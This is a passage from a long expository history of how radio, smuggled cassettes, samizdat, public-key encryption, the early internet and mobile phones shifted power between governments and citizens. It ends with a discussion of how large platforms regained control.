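Regulators also restricted one-sided broadcasting. From 1949 the FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover public controversies and air contrasting views, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies available. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987, which gave station owners more freedom over what they aired. By 1993, according to Pienkny, 610 stations carried the same program, hosted by the conservative Rush Limbaugh, and counties with more exposure to conservative talk radio shifted toward the Republicans in later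 elections.

### What listeners gained as voters

Radio also benefited people who could not broadcast, because it made them easier to inform. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, studied a relief program that distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935, when total spending by all American governments was around $12 billion a year. State governors decided how much each county received. Radio ownership ranged from 63 percent of households in New Jersey to 5 percent in Mississippi.

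The argument begins with a candidate for governor who has a fixed budget and wants votes. The votes gained from promising one more dollar per person to a county are proportional to:

*σ* × *t* × *f* × *u*′

*σ* is the chance that a resident hears the promise, *t* is the chance that the resident votes, *f* is how likely the resident is to be undecided between the candidates, and *u*′ is the value of another dollar to that resident. The candidate should move money between counties until this product is the same everywhere. If two counties are alike except that *σ* is 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other, a dollar wins twice as many votes in the first county at equal spending. The first county will therefore get more money until its residents value another dollar half as much as residents of the second do.

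*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999), an earlier version of the study covering about 3,000 counties, found that each additional percentage point of households with a radio raised relief spending by 0.62 percent. Of that, 0.55 came from informed voters' readiness to reward a governor and 0.07 from higher turnout. An increase of one standard deviation in radio ownership raised relief spending by 11 percent.

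Richer counties had more radios, but they also needed less relief and received less, so controlling for income and wealth strengthened the result. Some other difference between the counties could still explain part of it. For example, counties with many radios may have had better-organized citizens who would have pressed their governor even without radio.

Radio could therefore concentrate the power to speak while giving more people some influence over government spending. Rural people especially benefited, because broadcasts could reach farms that no daily newspaper served. This influence depended on competitive elections, since a dictator's subjects might know just as well who had cut their relief but be unable to vote in response.

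### Signals from abroad

A government that controlled every transmitter in its territory could still lose its monopoly to a station across the border. In the 1930s, British listeners who found the BBC's solemn Sunday programmes dull tuned in to Radio Luxembourg, which broadcast dance music and commercials from a country where the British Post Office had no authority. Competing jurisdictions had protected sixteenth-century printers in much the same way, but radio signals could cross borders without being smuggled.

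After Italy surrendered to the Allies in September 1943, German troops occupied the north and center of the country with the help of Italian fascists, and bands of partisans fought them. The BBC's Italian service broadcast more than four hours a day. It read the news and also used apparently meaningless phrases to tell particular groups when to expect a supply drop or an air raid.

Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, found a natural experiment in the sun. The BBC's signals reached Italy by reflecting off the upper atmosphere, and sunspots change how well it reflects them. The change differs with distance from the transmitter, so reception improved in some towns and worsened in others from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. Gagliarducci and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

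*Violence* = *β* × *BBC signal strength* + town effect + month effect

No record exists of partisan activity in each town, so the study counted episodes of Nazi and fascist violence in response to resistance as a proxy. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the number of episodes by almost three times relative to the monthly average.

Coordination seems to explain the effect better than persuasion does. The effect appeared in the same month as the better signal, did not last, and was stronger when a nearby city was close to liberation. Total exposure to the BBC was also unrelated to how towns voted in 1946. Two stations that mainly broadcast propaganda, one fascist and one run by the Allies in the liberated south, had no measurable effect. The main weakness is the measure of violence, because reprisals depended on the occupiers' decisions as well as the partisans'.

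Italy's fascist government tried to stop Italians from listening to the BBC. In 1940 it set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations, and by 1941 the penalty for listening was two months in jail, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of the radio. Neither measure worked well. The Soviet Union later went further. It ran jammers in its cities and had millions of wired loudspeakers that could receive only official programs, but many citizens still heard Western stations on shortwave.

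Listening was hard to police because a receiver gives off almost nothing that a patrol can detect from the street. Foreign stations could break a dictator's monopoly over news, but other governments usually ran them and chose what they broadcast. Resistance groups in occupied Europe that wanted to answer by radio needed their own transmitters, which German direction-finding crews could trace during transmissions.

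## Cassettes and public encryption: tools that governments could not recall

A cassette recorder, unlike a radio transmitter, gave off no signal that police could trace, and its owner needed no license, frequency or wire. By the 1970s recorders were cheap and common in much of the world, and anyone with two of them could copy a tape. Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, later spread from user to user in a similar way. Neither tool depended on a central operator that a government could shut down, and once copies had spread, a government could not recover them all.

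### Khomeini's tapes

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi of Iran controlled the country's radio and television, and his secret police, SAVAK, crushed most organized opposition. In 1964 he expelled Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a Shia cleric who had denounced him. Khomeini spent most of his exile in Najaf, a shrine city in Iraq. Thousands of Iranian pilgrims visited every year, and according to Vakili-Zad's *Organization, Leadership and Revolution* (1990), they smuggled his tapes and writings home. In a memoir excerpted in *How to send Imam's announcements to Iran* (oral-history.ir), one supporter describes hiding tape inside lamps and pasting announcements between the pages of books.

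In October 1978 Iraq forced Khomeini out, reportedly under pressure from the Shah, and he moved to a village near Paris. The move helped him because he could reach Tehran more easily by telephone from France. KSL's *Khomeini launched a revolution from a sleepy French village* describes how his aides turned a cottage and its garden into a media hub with telephones and tape recorders. They played his messages over the phone, supporters in Iran recorded them, and others copied the recordings for mosques and bazaars.

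Copies made this way multiply quickly. In Czechoslovakia in the 1980s, computer hobbyists shared pirated games on cassette, and On the Media's *How Cassette Tapes Changed the World* reports that a game could cross the country in about six days. If everyone who receives a tape makes five copies, the fifth round of copying produces 5⁵, or 3,125, tapes. Police who seize a tape in the third round prevent only the copies that would have come from it.

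### What the mosques contributed

Somebody still had to copy the tapes, pay for them and gather people to listen. According to Vakili-Zad, Iran's roughly 80,000 community mosques and 200,000 clerics were economically independent of the government. Underground groups called the Islamic Coalition Councils linked many of them, copied and distributed Khomeini's tapes, planned demonstrations and collected money from merchants. The Shah's secular opponents had no comparable network because he had banned or broken up the secular parties.

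Vakili-Zad uses an earlier revolt to argue that this organization was decisive. In June 1963 the government arrested Khomeini, and riots broke out in the main cities. Troops killed hundreds of people, and the revolt ended within days. The 1978 protests spread and continued, which Vakili-Zad attributes to the national network Khomeini had built since then. But Khomeini founded the councils in March 1963, before the riots, and in October 1964 they distributed 40,000 leaflets in Tehran without starting a revolution. The network must have needed time to grow, and much else had changed by 1978. Millions had moved to the cities, inflation had reduced middle-class incomes, and the Shah had relaxed some of his controls under foreign pressure over human rights.

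The evidence that the tapes caused the revolution is weaker than the evidence for the effects of radio. Hills happened to determine who could hear Rwanda's RTLM, but terrain did not determine who heard the tapes, which traveled by hand. The people who passed them on had good reason to keep no records, so most of the evidence is testimony. Mohsen Sazegara, one of Khomeini's aides, told On the Media that supporters duplicated the tapes by the thousands. The program's reporter, Simon Adler, added that when Khomeini used the tapes to call for strikes, "they happened", but that does not rule out other causes. *Small media, big revolution* (1994) is the standard account of the tapes and leaflets, and Sreberny and Mohammadi, who wrote it, both took part in the revolution. Vakili-Zad also relied largely on participants and religious scholars, and acknowledged that reliable information was scarce.

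Iranians also got around the Shah's broadcasters with copied letters and foreign radio. After the death of Khomeini's son, supporters distributed hundreds of thousands of copies of a letter in which Khomeini called on the army to liberate the country. A Tehran professor quoted in Time's *The Unknown Ayatullah Khomeini* said that Iranians were fighting autocracy "by means of Xerocracy". Many also listened to the BBC's Persian radio service. Torfeh and Sreberny's *The BBC Persian Service and the Islamic Revolution of 1979* describes how opposition activists telephoned London daily with details of protests, which the BBC could then report back to Iran. The Shah called the BBC his "number one enemy", though the British ambassador in Tehran had dismissed the Persian service as largely a waste of money.

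*Farmer–Herder Villages and the Revolution* finds that many rural areas resisted Khomeini's message and appeared to support the Shah. The tapes probably mattered most where mosques could organize listeners to march or strike, much as the BBC's Italian broadcasts helped partisans who were already organized.

### The new government keeps the transmitters

The monarchy fell on February 11, 1979. That day Sadegh Ghotbzadeh, one of Khomeini's former aides in France, became head of national radio and television. According to PBS's *Politics and the Press in Iran* (2004), the new rulers renamed the Shah's Ministry of Information but kept using it to censor the media. Revolutionary courts took over major newspapers or forced their sale, and *Ettela'at* and *Kayhan* became outlets for the government's views.

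Tapes had let a banned preacher reach the public, but they did not determine how his movement would govern. Khomeini's supporters used a decentralized tool to win, then inherited a centralized broadcasting system that they had little reason to break up. The government executed Ghotbzadeh in 1982 for allegedly plotting against Khomeini. Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, another aide from the French village and later Iran's first president, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by the Daily Herald that Khomeini had "restored a dictatorship".

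### Carbon paper and registered typewriters

Soviet dissidents used a slower method called samizdat, or self-publishing. They typed forbidden texts through several sheets of carbon paper, which might produce half a dozen legible copies at a time, and readers typed more. Even so, *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which reported on arrests and trials, appeared from 1968 until the early 1980s, and Western radio stations read samizdat texts to a much larger Soviet audience.

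Typewriters also left evidence, because each machine's letters had small defects. The Museum of Czech Literature's *Věra Jirousová's Remington typewriter* notes that Czechoslovakia's State Security tried to use these defects to identify the people who typed samizdat. In Romania, a decree that took effect on April 28, 1983 required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* says the decree's stated purpose was to stop anti-communist leaflets. Owners had to register again every year and explain why they needed a typewriter, according to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

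Samizdat stayed weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International attributes this to an exceptionally repressive political police. Typewriter registration was only one of their methods, so its separate effect is unknown, but a typewritten page could lead police to whoever had copied it. A cassette identified the preacher by his voice but revealed little about whose recorder had copied it, and Khomeini was out of the Shah's reach.

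### A key that anyone may know

Encryption hides the contents of a message, and for most of history it was mainly a tool of governments. One obstacle for everybody else was that sender and recipient had to agree on a secret key in advance, usually by meeting or by trusting a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way to avoid this in *New Directions in Cryptography*. They proposed that each person have two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it.

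The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, devised a practical version, now called RSA. A toy example shows how it works. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 along with another number, 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4³ = 64, and 64 ÷ 33 leaves 31

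The sender transmits 31. The recipient raises it to a private power, 7, and again keeps the remainder:

31⁷ ÷ 33 leaves 4

The recipient found the 7 by subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results, 2 × 10 = 20, then looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could do the same. Splitting 33 is easy, but a typical RSA key today uses a number of more than 600 digits, which an ordinary computer would take far too long to split by any published method.

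### Why American controls failed

American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a license. In 1991 a Senate bill called on communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain readable copies of messages. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, responded by giving away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that brought public-key encryption to personal computers. Users posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators examined for three years whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then he could not have recalled the program, just as the developer of an open-weight AI model cannot recall downloaded copies.

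The rules also treated printed books more leniently than software. In 1997 Zimmermann's company published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write, on more than 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Companies complained that to sell abroad easily, they generally had to limit their products to 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, used about 120 workstations to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching for the 128-bit keys in the American version would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign customers wanted stronger encryption and could increasingly buy it elsewhere. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products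 from 35 countries outside the United States.

The Clinton administration had proposed a compromise in April 1993. Manufacturers would put a government-designed chip called Clipper into telephones. It would encrypt calls strongly, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call began with a block of data that investigators could use to identify the key they needed, and the receiving chip checked a 16-bit code to verify the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a caller could keep trying false blocks until one passed the check, which would take about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts on average. The call would then be encrypted, but investigators would not know which key to request. Few buyers outside the government wanted the chip anyway, and foreigners had particularly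 little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, also challenged the export rules under the First Amendment. He sued in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's license to publish an encryption method he had devised. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

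The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the administration let companies export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a one-time review. It also let people post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Commercial pressure and foreign supply probably did the most to end the export controls, since the Supreme Court never decided the constitutional question and Blaze's discovery concerned only Clipper.

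The controls did have lasting effects. For most of the 1990s they discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

### New points of pressure

PGP was free but hard to use. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with it, and most of them failed. Strong encryption of private messages became common only when large companies built it in. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people. The keys stay on users' devices, so the company cannot read their messages. Users did not have to learn anything, but they now depended on WhatsApp to keep the feature. Anyone who switched to another encrypted service would also have to persuade their friends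 to switch.

App stores gave governments another way to restrict encrypted software. In 2024 China ordered Apple to remove the encrypted messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese store, and Apple complied. The apps still existed, but most iPhone owners in China had no easy way to install them.

Britain has pressured Apple over stored data. By default, Apple holds the keys to customers' iCloud files. Its optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most of this data only on customers' devices. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the option from British users after receiving a secret order to preserve its ability to read iCloud accounts. For almost two years, the government refused to confirm that the order existed. A tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026, according to Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The tribunal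 has not decided whether the order is lawful and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027.

The British government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a suspect's home or car, that online data should be no different, and that elected governments, not technology companies, should make such decisions. But to search one protected account, Apple would need a way to unlock others too, which thieves or foreign governments might exploit. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that Apple still offers this protection outside Britain. Competing jurisdictions therefore protect users elsewhere, but not British users who need Apple's cooperation.

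The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material would have included scanning encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded them, though the text was not final in late November. The exclusion should also cover scanning on a user's device before encryption, which critics regard as another form of mass interception. India can order large messaging services to identify who first sent a message in serious criminal cases, and Chinese law requires internet companies to help the authorities with decryption.

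The US Congress may vote in the second week of December 2026 on a defense bill that could include the STOP CSAM Act, which also concerns child sexual abuse material. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) argues that the act threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also backed Bernstein's lawsuit.

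Someone who already has strong encryption software can keep using it whatever Apple or WhatsApp decides, but it protects them only until someone breaks the underlying mathematics. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

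The two companies told the government about their findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. That gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems, and the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. But Diffie and Hellman published their work openly, whereas in December 2026 two companies and one government knew things about the world's encryption that its users did not. New software also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later.

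## The early internet: how publishing and organizing became cheap

Phil Zimmermann's encryption program reached other countries in 1991 because its users could post it online without asking the network's operators. Printing, radio and cassettes had each made some part of communication cheaper, but the internet gave ordinary people a cheap way to publish to strangers almost anywhere and to hear back from them. Choices by engineers and by American regulators, lawmakers and funding agencies made this possible.

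### Packets, open protocols and a simple network

In the 1960s, the phone company's central offices set up a circuit for each telephone call and held it open between the two callers. In packet switching, which Paul Baran had proposed for military networks, the sending computer instead cuts a message into short packets and labels each with its destination and place in the sequence. Machines called routers pass the packets along whatever route is available. The receiving computer puts them back in order and requests any that are missing.

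The U.S. Defense Department's research agency opened the first large packet network, ARPANET, in 1969. The Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, had built its network around central switching. According to Noll, Bell did not see ARPANET's advantages even when the government offered it the technology in the early 1970s. If Bell had accepted, one company might have decided who could join the network.

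In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a way to connect separate networks. It developed into TCP/IP, the set of rules, or protocol, that ARPANET adopted in 1983 and the internet still uses. Anyone could read the rules and build equipment that followed them without buying a license. A university or company could join by connecting to any network already on the internet that would accept its traffic.

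The designers also left most of the work to the computers at the edges of the network. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark explained why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). If a file crosses ten links that each deliver it intact 99 percent of the time, it has about a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of arriving intact. Better links would help, but a machine along the way could still damage the file while storing it. The receiving computer has to check the file anyway, so the links can stay simple.

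This engineering argument had a political consequence. Because network operators did not need to know what the packets were for, Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, could release the World Wide Web in 1991 without asking them to change anything. Two years later CERN gave up its rights to the software.

### Rules that kept telephone companies out of the way

Home users still reached the internet through a telephone line, and AT&T, which owned the Bell System, had long forbidden customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC struck down that ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to telephones. AT&T then made customers rent a protective connector. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, so people could buy a modem and plug it in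 themselves.

The FCC also decided in 1980 not to regulate computer services sold over telephone lines, and it later exempted them from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Most American households paid a flat monthly fee for local calls, so an evening online cost them little extra. Here regulation protected newcomers from the company that owned the wires, whereas the FCC's predecessor had helped the big radio networks in 1928.

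Public money paid for much of the early network. From the mid-1980s, the National Science Foundation funded a national backbone for universities and barred most commercial traffic from it. Private networks grew alongside it and took over when the foundation retired the backbone in 1995. They inherited tested technology and many users.

Liability law mattered too. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for an alleged libel in a forum it did not review. In 1995 a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company that moderated its forums therefore took a greater legal risk than one that ignored them.

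Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright are among the exceptions. John Locke had wanted people to be free to print and to answer for it afterward. Under Section 230, authors were still liable for their posts but hosts usually were not, so a small company could accept posts from thousands of strangers without reading them first. How much the law itself increased online publishing is hard to measure, because people in European countries also published online in large numbers, even though hosts there had narrower protection.

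### Minitel

State funding did not always produce an open network. In the early 1980s, France's telephone administration began giving households free terminals called Minitels, which they used to look up phone numbers, book trains and chat. By the mid-1990s France had more than six million terminals and about 25,000 services. Users paid by the minute on their phone bills, and the administration passed part of the money to whoever ran the service, so small providers could earn an income years before the web had a convenient way to pay.

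But providers needed the administration's approval. At first only newspapers could use the most lucrative billing arrangement, a concession to publishers who feared losing their advertising. Some entrepreneurs founded tiny newspapers just to qualify. Ordinary users could post messages on existing services, but a Minitel terminal could not run new software or host a service.

Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll argue in *Minitel* (2017) that the French system was less centralized than its reputation suggests, since private companies ran most services on their own computers and the underlying network used packet switching. In 1986 students used the newspaper *Libération*'s Minitel service to coordinate strikes against a university reform, which the government then withdrew. But the state kept the power to decide who could open a service and on what terms, a power no single body had over the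 internet of the 1990s.

### Benkler, Hindman and the difference between speaking and being heard

*The Wealth of Networks* (2006), by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, gave the fullest argument that these changes would benefit democracy. Benkler described twentieth-century mass media as a set of expensive hubs with cheap receivers at the ends. Only those who could pay for a hub, mainly governments and businesses that sold advertising, could address the whole public. Everyone else could talk to neighbors or make telephone calls, which reached far fewer people. The internet removed most of the cost of the hub and let the audience reply. Benkler expected the resulting public sphere to have "no obvious points of control", whether by government order or by purchase.

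Benkler did not think technology alone determined the outcome. The United States, Britain, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all had mass-circulation newspapers and radio in the 1930s, with very different results. He expected the internet to matter in authoritarian countries mainly because it could not be censored at just a few points, and in democracies mainly because it lowered costs.

He also recognized that public debate requires filtering out what is irrelevant or not credible, as well as letting everyone speak, and he called the filters "a critical point of control". In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Hindman wrote that speaking online was easy but that it "remains difficult to be heard". He found that the web's filters were already favoring a few sites. Search engines ranked pages partly by how many others linked to them, so popular sites were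 easier to find and attracted still more links. The most widely read political bloggers were mostly highly educated white men, many of them from elite universities.

If there were a million sites and each site's audience were inversely proportional to its rank, the second site would get half as large an audience as the first, and the tenth would get a tenth. The top ten sites would have about 20 percent of the total audience, and the bottom 500,000 together would have about 5 percent.

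Benkler replied to this kind of evidence that the internet should be compared with television, not with perfect equality. People who run small sites on a shared interest read one another's sites, and a story that matters to them can spread to larger sites. In October 2004 Sinclair, which owned or ran 62 American television stations, planned to show a film attacking the presidential candidate John Kerry shortly before the election. Bloggers helped organize a boycott of Sinclair's advertisers, its share price fell, and the company dropped its plan to show the whole film.

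Benkler and Hindman measure different things. The number of people who could publish without permission clearly rose, as Benkler argued, but the number who could count on a large audience rose much less. Hindman's data come from the 2000s, so attention was already concentrated before a few platforms dominated what people saw online.

### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Cheap communication might also help people without a large audience organize. This is hard to test because towns with good phone coverage tend to be richer and more urban, and cities have more protests anyway. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) uses lightning as an instrument for phone coverage. Strikes damage phone masts, so companies extended their networks more slowly in places with frequent storms.

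The study covers all of Africa from 1998 to 2012 and compares small areas within the same country. Most phones then could make calls and send texts but offered little access to the internet. Coverage increased protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in an area with full coverage than in one with none, depending on the source of the protest data. The effect was stronger in cities, in countries that were not democracies, and in countries where the government controlled traditional media.

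The main data come from news reports, but surveys asking people whether they had protested gave very similar results, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, a summary by the same researchers. This makes it less likely that phones simply helped reporters hear about protests. Lightning was also unrelated to protest in the years before mobile phones arrived. Based on the surveys, the researchers attribute about half of the effect to better information and half to easier coordination. Phones seem to have helped people act on grievances they already had.

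### A founder's classmates and the Russian protests of 2011

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, tested whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had contributed. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly fellow students. They brought in friends and relatives from their home towns, and VK became more useful to others there as more people joined. A city that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore tended to have more VK users in 2011. Sending more students a few years earlier or later did not have the same effect.

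Using this accident as an instrument in 625 cities, the study estimated that 10 percent more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. In an *Online Corrigendum*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which affected two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the test statistic for the instrument's strength fell from about 11 to 0.7, which means the instrument is too weak to use.

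They attribute the failure to the near-perfect correlation between the two corrected distances, which makes it hard for a regression that includes both to separate their effects from the instrument's. Replacing them with driving distances raised the statistic to about 14 and restored the results, at roughly 4 percentage points and 18 percent. The repair is reasonable, and controlling for only one of the distances gives a similar first step, but the researchers chose it after seeing the original version fail. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the plausible range for the first figure still runs from under 2 points to more than 11, and the simple correlation implies only about half a point.

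VK seems to have helped people plan protests rather than turned them against the government. Cities with more users gave pro-government candidates slightly more votes, if anything, and political posts on the site were on average neutral or favorable to the authorities. Protests were larger where activists' VK groups had more members and smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, as one would expect if people needed to be on the same service to make plans. Enikolopov and colleagues (2023), in a chapter also called *Social media and protest participation*, caution that the protests took the Russian government by surprise, and that a government that expects protests can censor or manipulate such a network.

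The protesters did not get the new election they demanded. The government restored direct elections for regional governors, with restrictions on who could run, and made it easier to register parties. In 2012 Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency, and parliament sharply raised the fines for illegal protests.

In *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019), Fergusson and Molina found a similar pattern across many countries. When Facebook added a language to its interface, protests increased in countries where people spoke it.

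### Mobile internet and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, looked at opinion instead of protest. Third-generation (3G) phone networks were the first on which people could comfortably browse the web and watch video. The study combined maps of their spread with interviews of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In simplified form, it estimated:

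*Confidence in government* = *γ* × *3G coverage* + personal and economic characteristics + region effect + year effect

The region and year effects serve the same purpose as the county and state-by-year effects in Wang's telegraph study. The estimate of *γ* was −0.063. Coverage in the average region rose by 39 percentage points over the decade, which implies that confidence fell by 0.063 × 39, or about 2.5 points, from an average of 51 percent. In regions where coverage jumped within a year, confidence fell afterward but had not been falling before. The older networks that carried only calls and texts had no such effect, which makes it more likely that online content was responsible.

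The effect disappeared in countries that censored the internet, even though 3G brought more people online there too. It was stronger than average where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. Confidence in government rose in the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark and Switzerland. Guriev and colleagues conclude that people were learning how their government behaved. That explanation fits the pattern well, but governments don't choose censorship at random, and people in a heavily censored country may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they have lost confidence.

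People can lose confidence in a government without gaining influence over it. In Europe, where voters could remove their leaders, the growth of 3G reduced the average governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populist parties gained 4.6 points and left-wing populist parties 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Studies of Germany, Britain and Italy found that before social media, broadband had instead reduced voting because people spent their time on entertainment.

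### Egypt and the limits of quick mobilization

In the popular view, the Arab uprisings of 2011 were the strongest evidence that the internet could be a tool of liberation. They began in Tunisia after Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire in December 2010. Videos of the protests that followed spread from phones to Facebook and satellite television. Another Tunisian vendor had done the same a few months earlier with little effect, presumably because nobody filmed it. In Egypt, activists used a Facebook page about a young man killed by police to call for protests on January 25, 2011. The government cut off most internet and mobile service three days later, but the crowds kept growing, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11.

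The army then took charge. In the parliamentary elections that followed, the alliance led by the Muslim Brotherhood, which had been building its organization since 1928, won almost half the seats. The main list of young revolutionaries won fewer than a dozen. The Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi became president in 2012. A year later, after huge protests against him, the army removed Morsi and killed hundreds of his supporters. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the takeover, became president in 2014. By then, a new law required protesters to notify the police, who could forbid a gathering.

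The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains such outcomes in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and sound equipment, and in the process built a staff that could make decisions together and survive disagreements. A movement that uses social media can fill a square in days without doing this work, but it then has trouble changing tactics or choosing people to negotiate. In June 2013 the Turkish government met some of the protesters who were occupying Gezi Park in Istanbul, but nobody could commit the rest to an agreement, and police cleared the park two days later. Tufekci therefore considers a large crowd weaker evidence of a movement's strength than it was in 1963.

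Weak organization only partly explains what happened in Egypt. It helps explain why the young activists lost the election, much as Khomeini's mosque network helps explain why clerics, rather than secular groups, took power after the Iranian revolution. But the Muslim Brotherhood was very well organized and still lost power to the army. In Tunisia, a powerful trade union federation helped rival parties negotiate a new constitution in 2014, but in 2021 the elected president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

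Protest movements in general have become less successful. Between 1900 and 2006, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns to change a regime succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones, according to Waging Nonviolence. For campaigns since 2010, Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports rates of under 34 percent and 8 percent, citing research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves, including their structure. In a 2025 report, UNPO, which represents unrecognized nations and minorities, advises movements to combine online mobilization with organization on the ground.

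Much else changed after 2006, so these figures do not test the internet's effect. The success rate of violent campaigns also fell, and by a larger proportion than that of nonviolent ones, even though armed groups do not usually lack structure. Governments may have become better at surviving both kinds of challenge.

Nepal's 2025 protests also complicate Tufekci's account, because a loosely organized movement managed to agree on a candidate online. That September, the government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets. Police killed at least 19 of them on September 8, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of people then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead an interim government. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office within the week, though she could do so only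 because the president and the army accepted her.

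## The internet since 2005: how platforms and states regained control

In 2025, young Nepalis debated their next leader on Discord, one of 26 platforms their government had blocked a few days earlier. Their debate depended on one American company's servers. Anyone could still use the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, without a license, but most people now reached one another through a few companies' services built on them. They also relied on access providers, which carry the packets and have to obey the local government.

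### What open standards could not prevent

Mark Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) calls an internet function centralized when one body or a small group has exclusive power to observe it, control it or profit from it. Nottingham has helped define web standards since the late 1990s. The document is RFC 9518, part of the series in which internet engineers publish their protocols.

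It distinguishes this kind of centralization from two others. Political centralization means one country can control how a function works across the whole internet. Technical centralization means the failure of a single machine or cable can bring a service down, and engineers usually fix it by adding spares. Adding spares doesn't change who owns the service, so a company can run its search engine from dozens of data centers and still be the only one that decides how to rank the results.

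Email shows how a few companies can gain control over the use of an open standard. Anyone may run a mail server and exchange messages with any other server. But fighting spam has made running one much harder, and each large provider decides in its own way what counts as spam. If a large provider starts rejecting a small server's messages, the owner can do little about it. Many people and organizations therefore leave their email to a big company, even though the protocol is still open.

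Chat services also had an open standard, XMPP, which let users of one service talk to users of another. Many of the largest operators that adopted it chose not to connect with other services. Suppose one service has 90 users and another has 10. If they connect, every user can reach 99 people. If they don't, users of the larger service can still reach 89, but users of the smaller one can reach only 9. The larger service loses little by refusing to connect, and new users have a strong reason to join it.

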